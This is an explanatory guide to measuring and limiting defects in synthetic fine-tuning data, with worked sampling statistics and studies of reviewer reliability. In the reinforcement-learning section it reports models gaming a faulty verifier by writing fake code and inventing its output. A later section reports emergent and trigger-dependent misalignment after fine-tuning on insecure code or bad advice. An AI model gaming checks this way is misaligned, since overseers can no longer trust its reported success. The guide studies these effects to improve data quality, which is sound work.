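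The same researchers added typing errors or bad grammar to other copies of the data, and neither ever lowered a model's score by more than about two points. They put these faults only in the text that the models read, such as the review or the question, and the loss covered only the answer, so the result is not evidence that word-choice errors are harmless. A model learns to cope with "emballage" when it appears in a customer's message, but learns to write the word when it appears in the agent's reply.

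The sharpest contrast between scattered and repeated errors comes from reinforcement learning. In this kind of training a model attempts tasks, a program called a verifier marks each attempt right or wrong, and the model becomes more likely to repeat what earned a good mark. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, gave models sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and built faults into the verifier:

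- A verifier that made moderate numbers of random mistakes slowed the training down but hardly changed the final result.
- A verifier that rejected correct answers in a common mathematical format also caused only a delay, because the models learned to avoid the format.
- A verifier that accepted answers close to the right one left the models stuck at a mediocre level. After about 50 steps it was approving almost everything.
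- A verifier that accepted any answer containing the word "python" ruined the models. They learned to write what looked like program code and then make up its output.

The verifier's initial error rate did not predict how much the models were harmed. When Egashira and colleagues made the verifier accept near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models ended up worse. A fixed set of training examples is less dangerous in one respect, because the model can't generate more of the errors that get rewarded. But developers who use an LLM judge to give rewards face the same problem, and should check which wrong answers it accepts as well as how many.

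Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found no harmless level of error in the answer key. Earlier research had found that a model trained on answers to mathematics problems that were supposedly all wrong did almost as well as one trained on right answers. Zhu and Kang read 20 of these answers and found that 8 were correct. They then used stronger models to search the whole set for correct answers, checked samples by hand and removed 16.4% of the set. A model trained on the remaining answers scored 9% lower on a standard test than one trained on correct answers. The loss grew from 1.5% when a tenth of the answers were wrong to 9.8% when all were.

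The two results are compatible. A verifier that errs at random may reject an attempt and accept the same one next time, so its mistakes tend to average out. A wrong entry in the answer key gives the wrong mark every time that question comes up. The wrong answers that Zhu and Kang used also came from the model they were training, so the model could easily relearn them. A defective synthetic example is like a wrong entry in the answer key, because it has the same fault each time the model sees it.

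### Flawed reasoning and false facts

The most encouraging evidence comes from fine-tuning on worked solutions. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, on a larger model's step-by-step solutions to competition mathematics problems. They mixed in thoroughly flawed solutions, also written by the larger model, that had made-up formulas and wrong answers.

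| Training solutions | Share of 500 test problems solved |
|---|---|
| Written by people, correct | 17% |
| Synthetic, all with the right final answer | 23% |
| Synthetic, 25% thoroughly flawed | 18% |
| Synthetic, 50% thoroughly flawed | 14% |
| Synthetic, 75% thoroughly flawed | 12% |
| Synthetic, all thoroughly flawed | 8% |

When a quarter of its training solutions were flawed, the model did as well as when it trained on correct solutions written by people. That is a low standard, because the model already solved 17% of the problems without fine-tuning when its prompt contained four worked examples. The flawed quarter lowered its score by 5 percentage points, more than a fifth, compared with the unmixed synthetic solutions. The comparison with human writing therefore mainly shows that synthetic solutions suit the model better. Their wording is closer to what the model would write, and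 the human solutions also worked better after Chandra and colleagues had a model paraphrase them.

Ordinary wrong solutions, which the larger model had produced while trying to be right, did less harm than the deliberately flawed ones. A model trained only on the ordinary ones solved 19% of the problems. The researchers read ten of them and found that six had only minor faults, such as a slip in arithmetic. They also read ten solutions with the right answer and found that four were fundamentally flawed and had reached it by luck. A solution with one bad step out of eight still contains seven that the model can learn from, and other solutions in the data will show the eighth done properly. The model's tolerance for errors has limits. On a number puzzle that demands an exact sequence of operations, the same small model scored 36% after training on solutions with right answers and 16% after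 training on wrong ones.

A false fact offers no such partial benefit. If a shop's refund period is 30 days and a reply gives it as 60, the reply's greeting and grammar may still be useful, but nothing in it would help the model learn the correct period. The model can't work out the shop's policy from general knowledge either, so it depends on other examples that state the policy correctly.

Learning new facts can also damage what a model already knows. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) trained a small Qwen model on facts such as the capital of a state, 8,000 that it already knew and 8,000 that it didn't. As the model learned the new ones, its accuracy on a separate set of familiar facts fell from 93% to 78%. Training on known facts alone caused no such fall. The damage was greatest where new names resembled existing ones.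 In a further test, up to a million new facts about random identifiers did almost no harm.

The new facts in the main experiment were true, but a false fact is usually new to the model too, so training on it may disrupt related knowledge as well as teach the model something false. Kaplan and colleagues cut the loss of old knowledge from about 15 points to 2 by penalising the model for drifting from its earlier predictions. This penalty doesn't stop the model from learning a false fact, such as a wrong refund period.

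### When narrow faults have broad effects

So far the damage has stayed close to the subject of the faulty examples, but in early 2025 Betley and colleagues reported an exception in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, without any warning to the user. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. This spread from a narrow fault to generally harmful behaviour is called emergent misalignment.

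In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect by fine-tuning models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Correct advice on the same subjects did not produce it. They propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, including malicious ones, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the malicious characters because they make that advice more probable. The model then also picks up those characters' other habits. The researchers found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that matched a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model behave badly, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

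In training sets of 6,000 examples, misbehaviour appeared once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong or 75% of the code was insecure. The internal pattern was already more active at 5%, when misbehaviour did not yet show up in the behaviour tests. Training on a further 120 examples of secure code was enough to restore good behaviour on those tests.

Later work casts doubt on tests of that kind. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and harmless conversations. On ordinary questions, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of its training examples were insecure code. When asked to format its answers as Python text, which resembled the bad examples, it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with only 20% insecure code. Some misalignment appeared with as little as 5%. Training on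 10,000 harmless conversations afterwards did not remove it. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for poisonous fish dishes. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) also reports that adding ordinary chat data to bad financial, medical or sports advice did not eliminate the misbehaviour.

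The bad examples in these experiments were deliberate and all harmed the user in a similar way. A generator's occasional mistakes aren't alike in this way, so there is little reason to fear that a few wrong refund periods will make the shop's model malicious. Clustered errors are more dangerous. If the patronising replies in the batch all go to customers who mention their age, the model may be courteous in every general test but patronising to older people. Reviewers can find such a cluster by reading the batch, but they can't see the traits that sometimes pass between models through innocent-looking text (subliminal learning).

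### Setting a limit for each kind of defect

None of these studies gives a tolerable defect rate that another project could copy. Neither does Article 10 of the EU AI Act, which requires data for high-risk AI systems to be, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for their purpose. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies to most such systems from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to as late as December 2027.

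Developers can instead measure the tolerance of their own model by corrupting some of its training data on purpose. For the kitchenware shop, the procedure might run as follows:

1. Reviewers check and correct 4,000 exchanges. One reading of each costs $1,200 at the shop's rate, and corrections cost extra. People must do this carefully even if the examples come from people, since Zhu and Kang had to correct 372 of 600 examples in a widely used database-query set.
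2. The developers fine-tune a model on the clean exchanges. This is the control that Ouyang and colleagues lacked.
3. They make copies of the set in which 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of the exchanges have one kind of defect, keeping the total at 4,000. The defects should imitate those that reviewers have found in the generator's output, including any tendency to repeat or cluster.
4. They train three models on each copy, with a different random starting point each time, because a difference smaller than the spread between such runs means nothing.
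5. They test every model on questions from real customers, with answers taken from the shop's policy and not from the generator. Some of the questions must resemble the corrupted examples.
6. They plot the loss in quality against the share of defects, decide how much loss they can accept, and read off the limit.

With invented results, the outcome might look like this. The losses are in percentage points compared with the clean control.

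| Defect added | What the test measures | Loss at 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | Acceptable loss | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same false refund period each time | Correct answers about policy | 1 | 3 | 9 | 20 | 1 | 1% |
| A different false refund period each time | Correct answers about policy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5% |
| Wrong label | Messages sorted correctly | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5% |
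| Word-choice error in the reply | Replies free of wrong words | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5% |
| Patronising reply to an older customer | Acceptable replies to customers who mention their age | 4 | 9 | 20 | 35 | 0 | Below 1% |

This takes 63 training runs, 60 on corrupted data and 3 on clean. The developers can save money by starting with the 10% copies and dropping any kind of defect that does no measurable harm even at that rate. They should confirm the chosen limits with one run at full size, because a 1% error rate means 40 copies of a mistake in 4,000 exchanges but 500 in 50,000.

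Setting a separate limit for each kind of error changes what reviewers need to do. Suppose that the 13% of defective exchanges in the shop's batch consists of 6% with the same false refund period, 3% with a wrong label, 3% with a word-choice error and 1% with a patronising reply. The wrong labels and word-choice errors are already within their limits, so reviewers don't need to look for them, but the false refund period is over its limit. If reviewers read everything and catch 80% of each kind of defect, 600 of the 3,000 exchanges with the false period will remain, or 1.3% of what is left. To get down to 1%, they would have to catch just over 85%.

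## How many examples to read before accepting a batch

The limits in the last table are useful only if the developers know how many defects their batch contains, and so far the shop has taken its 13% defect rate from other people's data. To measure the rate themselves, the developers read a few dozen raw examples, fix the rules for what counts as a defect, and draw a random sample. They use it either to estimate the defect rate or to decide whether the batch is good enough, and then act on the whole batch. For the shop, this first round of reading costs less than $100.

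### Read raw examples first

*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes how far a project can get before anyone reads its data. To test LLM judges, Ballı had a DeepSeek model write a true and a false answer about each of several hundred Turkish passages, then had three judges pick the true one. One judge, GLM, picked it 54% of the time on 50 items and 64% on 500, where the larger sample narrowed the confidence interval to 60–68%. GLM had scored 96% on an English set, and Ballı considered its limited training on Turkish a plausible cause of the difference. When a Gemini model wrote the answers instead, GLM got every item right, which suggested that DeepSeek's false answers were unusually hard for it.

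None of DeepSeek's false answers was valid. The program limited the judges to five tokens, enough to reply "A" or "B", and applied the same limit to DeepSeek when it wrote the false answers. Of these, 81.0% were the start of a polite phrase such as "Of course", 12.2% copied the true answer word for word, and the rest were other fragments. After Ballı set a separate limit for writing, 98.8% were valid and GLM picked the true answer every time. Ballı had already noticed that DeepSeek's answers averaged two words and Gemini's forty-five, but had based a theory on the difference without reading the answers.

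This set was meant for testing judges, but a training set can fail in the same way, and a larger sample of verdicts about broken text only makes a meaningless number more precise. Ballı now recommends reading 15 to 20 raw items for every combination of generator, language and prompt template. To have a chance C of seeing at least one faulty item when a share p is faulty, a reader needs

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

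items. For a 99% chance, that means 13 items if 30% are faulty and 44 if 10% are. Twenty readings therefore catch gross failures but would miss a fault in 5% of the items more than a third of the time.

The shop's developers read 30 exchanges, which costs $9. Suppose they find four defects, including two replies that promise a 60-day refund on a kettle. They put the correct refund policy in the prompt and generate all 50,000 exchanges again for $500. The figures from here on are for this second batch.

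### Fix the rules and draw at random

Reading raw outputs also shows developers what their rules should cover. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine people graded a model's attempts to pick out names from tweets. Two began by failing any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they decided that most of the items being proper nouns was enough. One participant who had chosen criteria before grading anything regretted it and told the researchers, "you should enforce that we all look at at least 20 examples first."

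The researchers doubt that such criteria ever become completely fixed. Each review still needs a single version, because a defect rate that mixes two sets of rules doesn't show how many examples fail under either one. The shop's developers should write the rules down after the raw reading and before the reviewers judge the sample used to calculate the defect rate. If an exchange in that sample requires a rule change, the reviewers have to judge the sample's earlier exchanges again. The defect rate excludes the 30 raw exchanges because they come from the old batch.

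The sample must be random. A program should number the exchanges and give each the same chance of selection, because the first 200 in the file may all come from one template. Looking for suspicious exchanges is a good way to find defects, but it gives a poor estimate of how common they are. Estimates of the error rate in TACRED, a dataset of sentences labelled with the relation between two things they mention, have varied widely. According to the survey *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), TACRED's creators read 300 examples and estimated that 6.7% were wrong. A later team estimated about 50% from a smaller and biased sample. A third team read everything and found 23.9%.

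The creators found 20 errors in 300 readings, which puts the 95% confidence interval for the error rate at 4% to 10%. If 23.9% of the labels had been wrong by their rules, they should have found about 72 errors, so chance cannot explain their low figure. They must have missed errors or judged more leniently, which is why developers have to measure reviewers' recall separately.

### From a sample to an estimate

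Suppose the shop's reviewers read 200 random exchanges and find 6 defects, or 3%. Wilson's formula turns k defects in n readings into a confidence interval:

[k + z²/2 ± z √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)] / (n + z²)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96 and z² is 3.84. With the shop's numbers, the interval is (7.92 ± 5.10) / 203.84, or 1.4% to 6.4%. In the batch of 50,000, that is about 700 to 3,200 defective exchanges, with a best estimate of 1,500.

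In effect, the formula centres the interval on the rate the reviewers would have found with about four extra readings, two of them defective. This moves the centre away from zero. If reviewers find no defects, the older textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives an interval of exactly 0% to 0%, as if 200 clean readings proved the other 49,800 examples clean. In simulations, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that the textbook formula's 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time with 100 readings. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) found that they contained it 60% of the time or less in some samples of under 50 when the true rate was near 0% or 100%.

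The main alternative is the exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson. Its lower end is the true defect rate at which 2.5% of samples would contain 6 or more defects, and its upper end is the rate at which 2.5% would contain 6 or fewer. For the shop, it runs from 1.1% to 6.4%. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson's interval because the exact one is wider than necessary. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, prefer the exact one because it is more cautious, but the choice makes little difference at the shop's sample size.

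The number of exchanges read matters much more. The table shows what the shop would learn from samples of different sizes if 3% of the exchanges in each were defective.

| Exchanges read | Defects found | 95% interval | Defective exchanges in the batch | Cost of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 1.0–8.5% | 500–4,200 | $30 |
| 200 | 6 | 1.4–6.4% | 700–3,200 | $60 |
| 500 | 15 | 1.8–4.9% | 900–2,400 | $150 |
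| 2,000 | 60 | 2.3–3.8% | 1,200–1,900 | $600 |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many readings. Batch size has almost no effect on the width unless the sample is a large part of the batch, so 200 readings give an interval nearly as narrow for 5 million exchanges as for 50,000.

Published audits tend to be small. Among the publications surveyed in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, the median sample size behind a reported error rate was 200, and no publication gave a statistical reason for its sample size. The survey recommends at least 500. A later paper, *Agent-R²* (2026), reports an audit of only 100 synthetic examples, of which 14 did not fully match their intended workflow. The 95% confidence interval for that 14% error rate runs from 9% to 22%.

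### Deciding without estimating

Sometimes developers don't need to know the defect rate, only whether the batch is good enough. Acceptance sampling comes from manufacturing, and the US military used it to check equipment on delivery. Klie and colleagues propose it for annotated data. The developers choose four numbers in advance, for which the more relaxed of the paper's two settings uses these values:

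- The acceptable defect rate is 2%.
- The unacceptable defect rate is 5%.
- The producer's risk, the chance of rejecting a batch that is at the acceptable rate, is at most 5%.
- The consumer's risk, the chance of accepting a batch that is at the unacceptable rate, is at most 20%.

A single sampling plan then consists of a sample size n and a maximum number of defects c. If a share p of a large batch is defective, the chance of acceptance is

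P(accept) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to c,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i examples from n. To find the smallest plan, a program starts at c = 0 and raises c until some sample size keeps both risks within their limits. With c = 7, the consumer's risk calls for at least 204 readings, but by then the producer's risk is already over 5%. With c = 8, 226 readings satisfy both. The shop would read 226 exchanges for $68 and accept the batch if it found no more than 8 defects.

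| True defect rate | Chance that the plan accepts the batch |
|---|---|
| 1% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 96% |
| 3% | 76% |
| 4% | 45% |
| 5% | 20% |

Statisticians call a graph of these chances the plan's operating characteristic curve, which the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* explains. If a batch's defect rate is between 2% and 5%, whether it is accepted depends largely on luck. If the shop had adopted this plan before reading, 6 defects in the first 200 exchanges would not have been enough to accept or reject the batch. It would still have passed with up to two more defects in the remaining 26, but a third would have meant rejection.

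The consumer's risk is the chance that the plan accepts a batch that is at 5%. Klie and colleagues wrongly describe it as the chance that an accepted batch is below the acceptable rate. That chance also depends on how many bad batches the generator produces. Suppose 90 of 100 batches are at 2% and 10 are at 5%. The plan accepts about 86 of the good batches and 2 of the bad, so about 2% of the accepted batches are bad. If instead 10 are at 2% and 90 are at 5%, it accepts about 10 good batches and 18 bad ones, so nearly two thirds of the accepted batches are bad.

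Other plans reduce reading when early results are clear. In a double plan, reviewers read a first sample and take a second only if the first is inconclusive. For a batch of 1,000, one of the paper's plans uses two samples of 144. Reviewers accept the batch after the first sample if it has at most 3 errors and reject it if it has more than 9. Otherwise, they read the second sample and reject the batch if the two samples have more than 9 errors in total.

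A sequential plan allows a decision after every reading. It divides the probability of the results so far at the unacceptable defect rate by their probability at the acceptable rate. With the relaxed settings, each defect multiplies that ratio by 0.05/0.02 = 2.5, and each clean example multiplies it by 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97. Reviewers accept the batch when the ratio falls to 0.20/0.95 ≈ 0.21 and reject it when the ratio reaches 0.80/0.05 = 16. If the shop found no defects, it could accept after 51 readings, and each defect would delay acceptance by about 30 readings. Four defects in the first 32 readings would lead to rejection. If the true rate lies between the two limits, reviewers may have to read many examples before reaching a decision, so Klie and colleagues recommend capping the number of readings.

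They claim that acceptance sampling can cut the number of readings by up to 50% compared with estimating the error rate. To test this, they simulated reviews of two datasets with known errors: IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, and CoNLL 2003, a set of sentences with names marked. The table gives the average number of readings with the relaxed settings. The two estimates aim for a margin of error of 2 percentage points.

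| Method | IMDB (2.0% wrong) | CoNLL 2003 (6.4% wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Single plan | 305 | 278 |
| Double plan, samples read in full | 350 | 314 |
| Double plan, second sample stopped early | 348 | 185 |
| Sequential plan without a cap | 620 | 92 |
| Sequential plan with a cap | 155 | 98 |
| Estimate, planned for a 2% rate | 260 | 288 |
| Estimate, planned for a 5% rate | 501 | 443 |

The claimed saving holds for the capped sequential plan, which needed 40% fewer readings on IMDB and 66% fewer on CoNLL 2003 than the estimate that required less reading. It doesn't always hold for single plans. On IMDB, the single plan needed 39% fewer readings than an estimate planned for a 5% rate, but 17% more than one planned for a 2% rate. On both datasets, reading both samples of a double plan in full took more work than the single plan.

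The single plan for IMDB also uses more readings than the stated risks require. Its 305 readings match a plan that allows 10 errors, which would accept a batch with a 5% error rate only about 10% of the time, when the permitted risk is 20%. The 226-reading plan meets that limit with 13% fewer readings than the lower estimate.

A fixed sample also lets the shop estimate roughly how many defects to expect, which it needs to budget for repairs. A sequential plan tends to stop when the count is unusually high or low, so the defect rate at that moment is a poor guide to the whole batch. For a single large batch such as the shop's, a fixed sample with an interval is more useful. Sequential plans are better suited to projects where a new batch arrives every week and reviewers mostly need to know which ones to send back.

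### Defects too rare for the sample

A sample that is large enough to estimate a 3% defect rate can easily miss a rare but serious fault. If reviewers read n exchanges and find no example of a fault, they can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n. After 300 clean readings, up to 1% of the batch could still have the fault, which for the shop means 500 exchanges. (Wilson's formula puts the limit at 1.3%, because it leaves only a 2.5% chance of error at that end instead of 5%.)

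Now suppose that 1 exchange in 1,000 contains a patronising reply to an older customer, or 50 in the whole batch. A sample of 300 includes at least one of them with probability

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26,

so reviewers would miss the fault entirely about three times in four. For a 95% chance of seeing it even once, they need about 3,000 readings, at a cost of $900.

Reviewers can spend much less by sampling only the exchanges where the fault is likely to be. For example, a program can find the exchanges in which a customer mentions their age. If there are 500 of these and they include all 50 patronising replies, 10% of the group is defective. Reading 30 of them at random then costs $9 and has about a 96% chance of finding at least one patronising reply. This method works only for faults that someone has already thought of.

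### Languages, topics and templates

Stratified sampling applies the same idea to estimates. The developers divide the batch into groups, such as languages or topics, and draw a separate random sample from each. An overall rate for a multilingual batch could hide a language that is almost entirely unusable, as Kanuri was in the African data, so reviewers need to read enough examples from each group.

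Suppose the shop's 200 readings divide by topic like this:

| Topic | Share of the batch | Exchanges read | Defects | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 20% | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 50% | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Product questions | 30% | 60 | 1 | 1.7% |

Refunds look worst, but with only 40 readings their interval runs from 4% to 23%. The reviewers read another 160 refund exchanges and find 16 more defects, which keeps the rate at 10% and narrows the interval to 7–15%. They must not now add everything up and report 22 defects in 360 readings, or 6.1%, because more than half of those readings are about refunds. The correct estimate weights each topic by its share of the batch:

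0.20 × 10% + 0.50 × 1% + 0.30 × 1.7% ≈ 3%.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes a way to automate the search for the worst group. A model uses the verdicts so far to predict which group is most likely to fall short, and reviewers read examples from that group next. The statistical guarantee holds whenever they choose to stop, unlike that of an ordinary confidence interval. The researchers tested the method on 448 science questions, using simulated verdicts that made chemistry the weak subject, so its value for real training data is still unknown.

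Examples that share a template often share its faults, so Klie and colleagues warn that their methods assume independent errors. This assumption matters less for estimating the error rate of a finished batch if a program draws individual exchanges at random, because the sample is then representative even when errors are clustered. It becomes a problem when reviewers read groups of exchanges from the same template, for instance ten from each of 20 templates, or when developers want to predict how often the generator will err with new templates.

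In those cases, 200 readings contain less information than 200 independent ones. Anglin recommends dividing the sample size by the design effect,

1 + ρ(B − 1),

where B is the number of readings per template and ρ is the share of the variation in verdicts that comes from differences between templates. With ρ = 0.1 and B = 10, the design effect is 1.9, and 200 readings are worth about 105. Anglin's simulations show that a further correction for the small number of templates is necessary, which lowers the figure to 92. The shop's interval would then widen from 1.4–6.4% to 1.0–8.8%. If every template were either entirely good or entirely bad, ρ would be 1, and the 200 readings would be worth only 20 before that correction. Reading one exchange from each of 200 templates avoids most of the problem at no extra cost.

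### Acting on the whole batch

Correcting the 6 defects in the sample would barely change the batch, so the developers need to look for what the defects have in common. *X-Coder* (2026) describes an audit of 150 synthetic programming tasks, each with tests to check a solution. In 12.7% of the tasks, the expected test results were wrong, and 94% of the wrong ones had the same cause. These tasks didn't specify a format for input and output, which left the expected results empty. The researchers added a filter that rejects every task with this fault.

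If the filter works perfectly, it leaves wrong test results in about 0.8% of the original tasks. But that figure is based on about one remaining error in 150 readings, so the true rate could be as high as nearly 4%. Reviewers would need to read a fresh sample of the filtered data to find out. For *XDomainBench* (2026), a set of science test questions, six doctoral students read half of the dataset, found faults in 0.4% of it, and used those faults to write screening rules for the other half. Such rules catch only the kinds of fault the students had already seen.

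Refunds are the obvious target for the shop, since they account for about two thirds of the estimated defects. Generating the 10,000 refund exchanges again from a better prompt would cost $100. If the defects have no common cause, the developers can accept the batch as it is, discard it, or pay people to read all of it.

Any repair requires a new random sample, because the old one was drawn before the data changed. Developers should not resample a rejected batch that nobody has changed. Under the plan of 226 readings, a batch with 5% defects has a 20% chance of passing, but the chance rises to 49% if developers draw up to three samples and stop at the first that passes.

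## Choosing reviewers and checking their work

In estimating 3%, the shop assumed that its reviewers noticed every defect in the 200 exchanges and flagged no sound ones, but real reviewers make both kinds of mistake. How many defects they miss depends partly on what they know and partly on how the developers set up the work. The developers can measure how many are missed by planting defects of their own.

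### What reviewers need to know

Reviewers need to be native speakers to spot wrong words, because someone who learned the language later may assume that an odd word is one they don't know. To spot false statements, reviewers need to know the subject, or have the source and be able to understand it. The people a remark is meant for can best judge whether it would offend them.

General education can't replace knowledge of the subject. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) asked 12 graduates with teaching experience to rate teaching videos, one of which explained meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. The narrator said that DNA is copied in an early stage of meiosis, but it is copied before meiosis begins. All 12 accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one admitted to not knowing enough to judge it. The researchers' LLM judge caught the mistake.

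Reviewers' backgrounds also affect their judgments of social fit. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which demographic background influenced what people found offensive, and social and political attitudes influenced what they marked as sexist. It also examines 2,667 labelling and rating tasks from papers on language technology published between 2018 and 2025. Those papers often omitted the reviewers' language proficiency and training, so readers can't judge whether the reviewers were qualified.

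The shop can divide the review among people who know different things. A native English speaker can look for wrong words, a member of the support staff can check labels and refund promises, and a few customers in their seventies can read the replies to people who mention their age.

### Qualified reviewers who disagree

Even native speakers can misjudge text in their own language. DeRenzi and colleagues had linguists rate synthetic sentences in ten African languages, and also tested how many readers a reliable rating takes. In that test, ten native-speaking linguists rated the same 400 Kanuri sentences for readability, from 1 to 7. Four models had each written 100 of the sentences, and the linguists didn't know which model had written which sentence.

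Three of the ten reviewers rated GPT-4o highest of the four models, and two of them gave it an average of 6.6 or more. The other seven rated it lowest, with averages of 1.4 or less. The lead reviewer later said that GPT-4o's sentences were good Hausa, a different language spoken in the same region. The instructions called for low scores for text in the wrong language, so the three who rated it highest were wrong. They may have rated how well the sentences read without checking the language.

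The researchers then repeatedly drew small groups of raters from the ten to see how much the average score varied from group to group. They also calculated the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when different groups of raters would give each sentence about the same average score. A value of 0.5 counts as moderate reliability.

| Model | Width of the 95% interval, two raters | Width with four raters | Raters needed for moderate reliability |
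|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.86 points | 3.91 points | Not reached with ten |
| GPT-4.5 | Not given | Not given | Not reached with ten |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.60 points | 2.13 points | Six, reading 50 sentences |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Not given | Not given | Five, reading 35 sentences |

The scale is only 6 points long, so two raters' average for GPT-4o could have fallen almost anywhere on it. Extra raters improved reliability more than extra sentences did, yet most of the African-language samples had only two or three readers. If a project hired two of these ten linguists at random, it would have a 53% chance of getting at least one of the three who preferred the Hausa, and a 7% chance of getting two of those three.

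Vague instructions can cause equally large disagreements. In *HPLT 3.0*, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) asked fluent speakers to mark web texts that seemed unnatural, such as obvious machine translation or lists of words written for search engines. One Czech reader marked 34% of texts and another marked 1%. The researchers attribute this to a fuzzy definition and the subjectivity of the question. Their 95% interval for Czech, 24–30%, contains neither reader's figure because it accounts only for chance in which texts people happened to read.

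### Measuring agreement

Developers can find such disagreements by having two people judge the same examples independently. Suppose a second reviewer reads the shop's 200 exchanges without seeing the first reviewer's verdicts, with this result:

| | Second reviewer flags | Second reviewer passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer flags | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| First reviewer passes | 1 | 193 | 194 |
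| Total | 5 | 195 | 200 |

The two reviewers agree on 197 of the 200 exchanges, or 98.5%, but almost all of that agreement is about exchanges with nothing wrong in them. A second reviewer who passed everything without reading it would have agreed with the first on 194 exchanges, or 97%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance. The first reviewer flags 3% of the exchanges and the second flags 2.5%. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would agree on a share

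0.03 × 0.025 + 0.97 × 0.975 ≈ 0.9465

of the exchanges. Kappa is the part of the remaining room for agreement that they actually achieve:

κ = (0.985 − 0.9465) / (1 − 0.9465) ≈ 0.72.

For the reviewer who passes everything unread, observed and expected agreement are both 97%, so kappa is 0. When defects are rare, developers should therefore look at kappa or the flagged exchanges rather than the percentage of agreement.

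A high kappa shows that reviewers apply the same standard, but it doesn't prove that their verdicts are right. Two of the linguists who preferred the Hausa would have agreed with each other, and the 12 teachers agreed about meiosis. If the shop's instructions mistakenly gave the refund period as 60 days, careful reviewers would all pass the same false promise. Only a comparison with known answers can show whether the reviewers' standard is correct.

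### When reviewers see the model's answer

Reviewers of synthetic data usually see the model's answer before forming their own opinion. This creates a risk of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, and of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains, in a summary of earlier research, that automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice and also to miss problems the machine didn't point out.

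Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how well people catch errors in suggestions they believe come from an AI. They recruited 2,784 people through the survey platform Prolific and showed each of them ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table had a statement above it, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the participant had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and put errors in some of them.

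Participants caught 82% of the errors that resembled typing mistakes, such as swapped digits, and 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong row or column. But they caught just 31% of the errors that they could recognise only by applying the rules printed on the screen. Most participants (79%) also rejected a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the accounting rules. With only ten tables, each rate depends on very few cases, but the pattern suggests that the share of misspellings a reviewer catches doesn't reliably predict the share of refund policy breaches they would catch.

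Some participants in the experiment had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer wrong suggestions, which Beck and colleagues present as a danger, but they also rejected fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. People who distrusted AI missed fewer errors than people who liked it, but they also rejected more correct figures. Everyone saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how participants would have done without them.

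*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) compared people who labelled text unaided with people who saw labels suggested by a language model. The 410 participants assigned themes to quotations from community discussions, mostly about vaccination in New York. Five people labelled each quotation.

| New York quotations, suggestions from GPT-4 | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
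|---|---|---|
| Overlap between GPT-4's labels and those chosen by at least three of five people | 40% | 81–87% |
| Overlap with those chosen by all five | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average time per quotation | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

The suggestions also changed what participants found. Unaided participants found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 4 of 200 quotations, while those who saw suggestions found it in 19 and were more confident in their answers. Participants who saw suggestions may have taken longer because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, but the suggestions clearly didn't save time. Because the themes are open to interpretation, nobody can say how many of the adopted labels were wrong. The experiment shows that shared suggestions raise agreement between reviewers whether or not the suggestions are good, which is another reason not to treat agreement as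 proof of quality.

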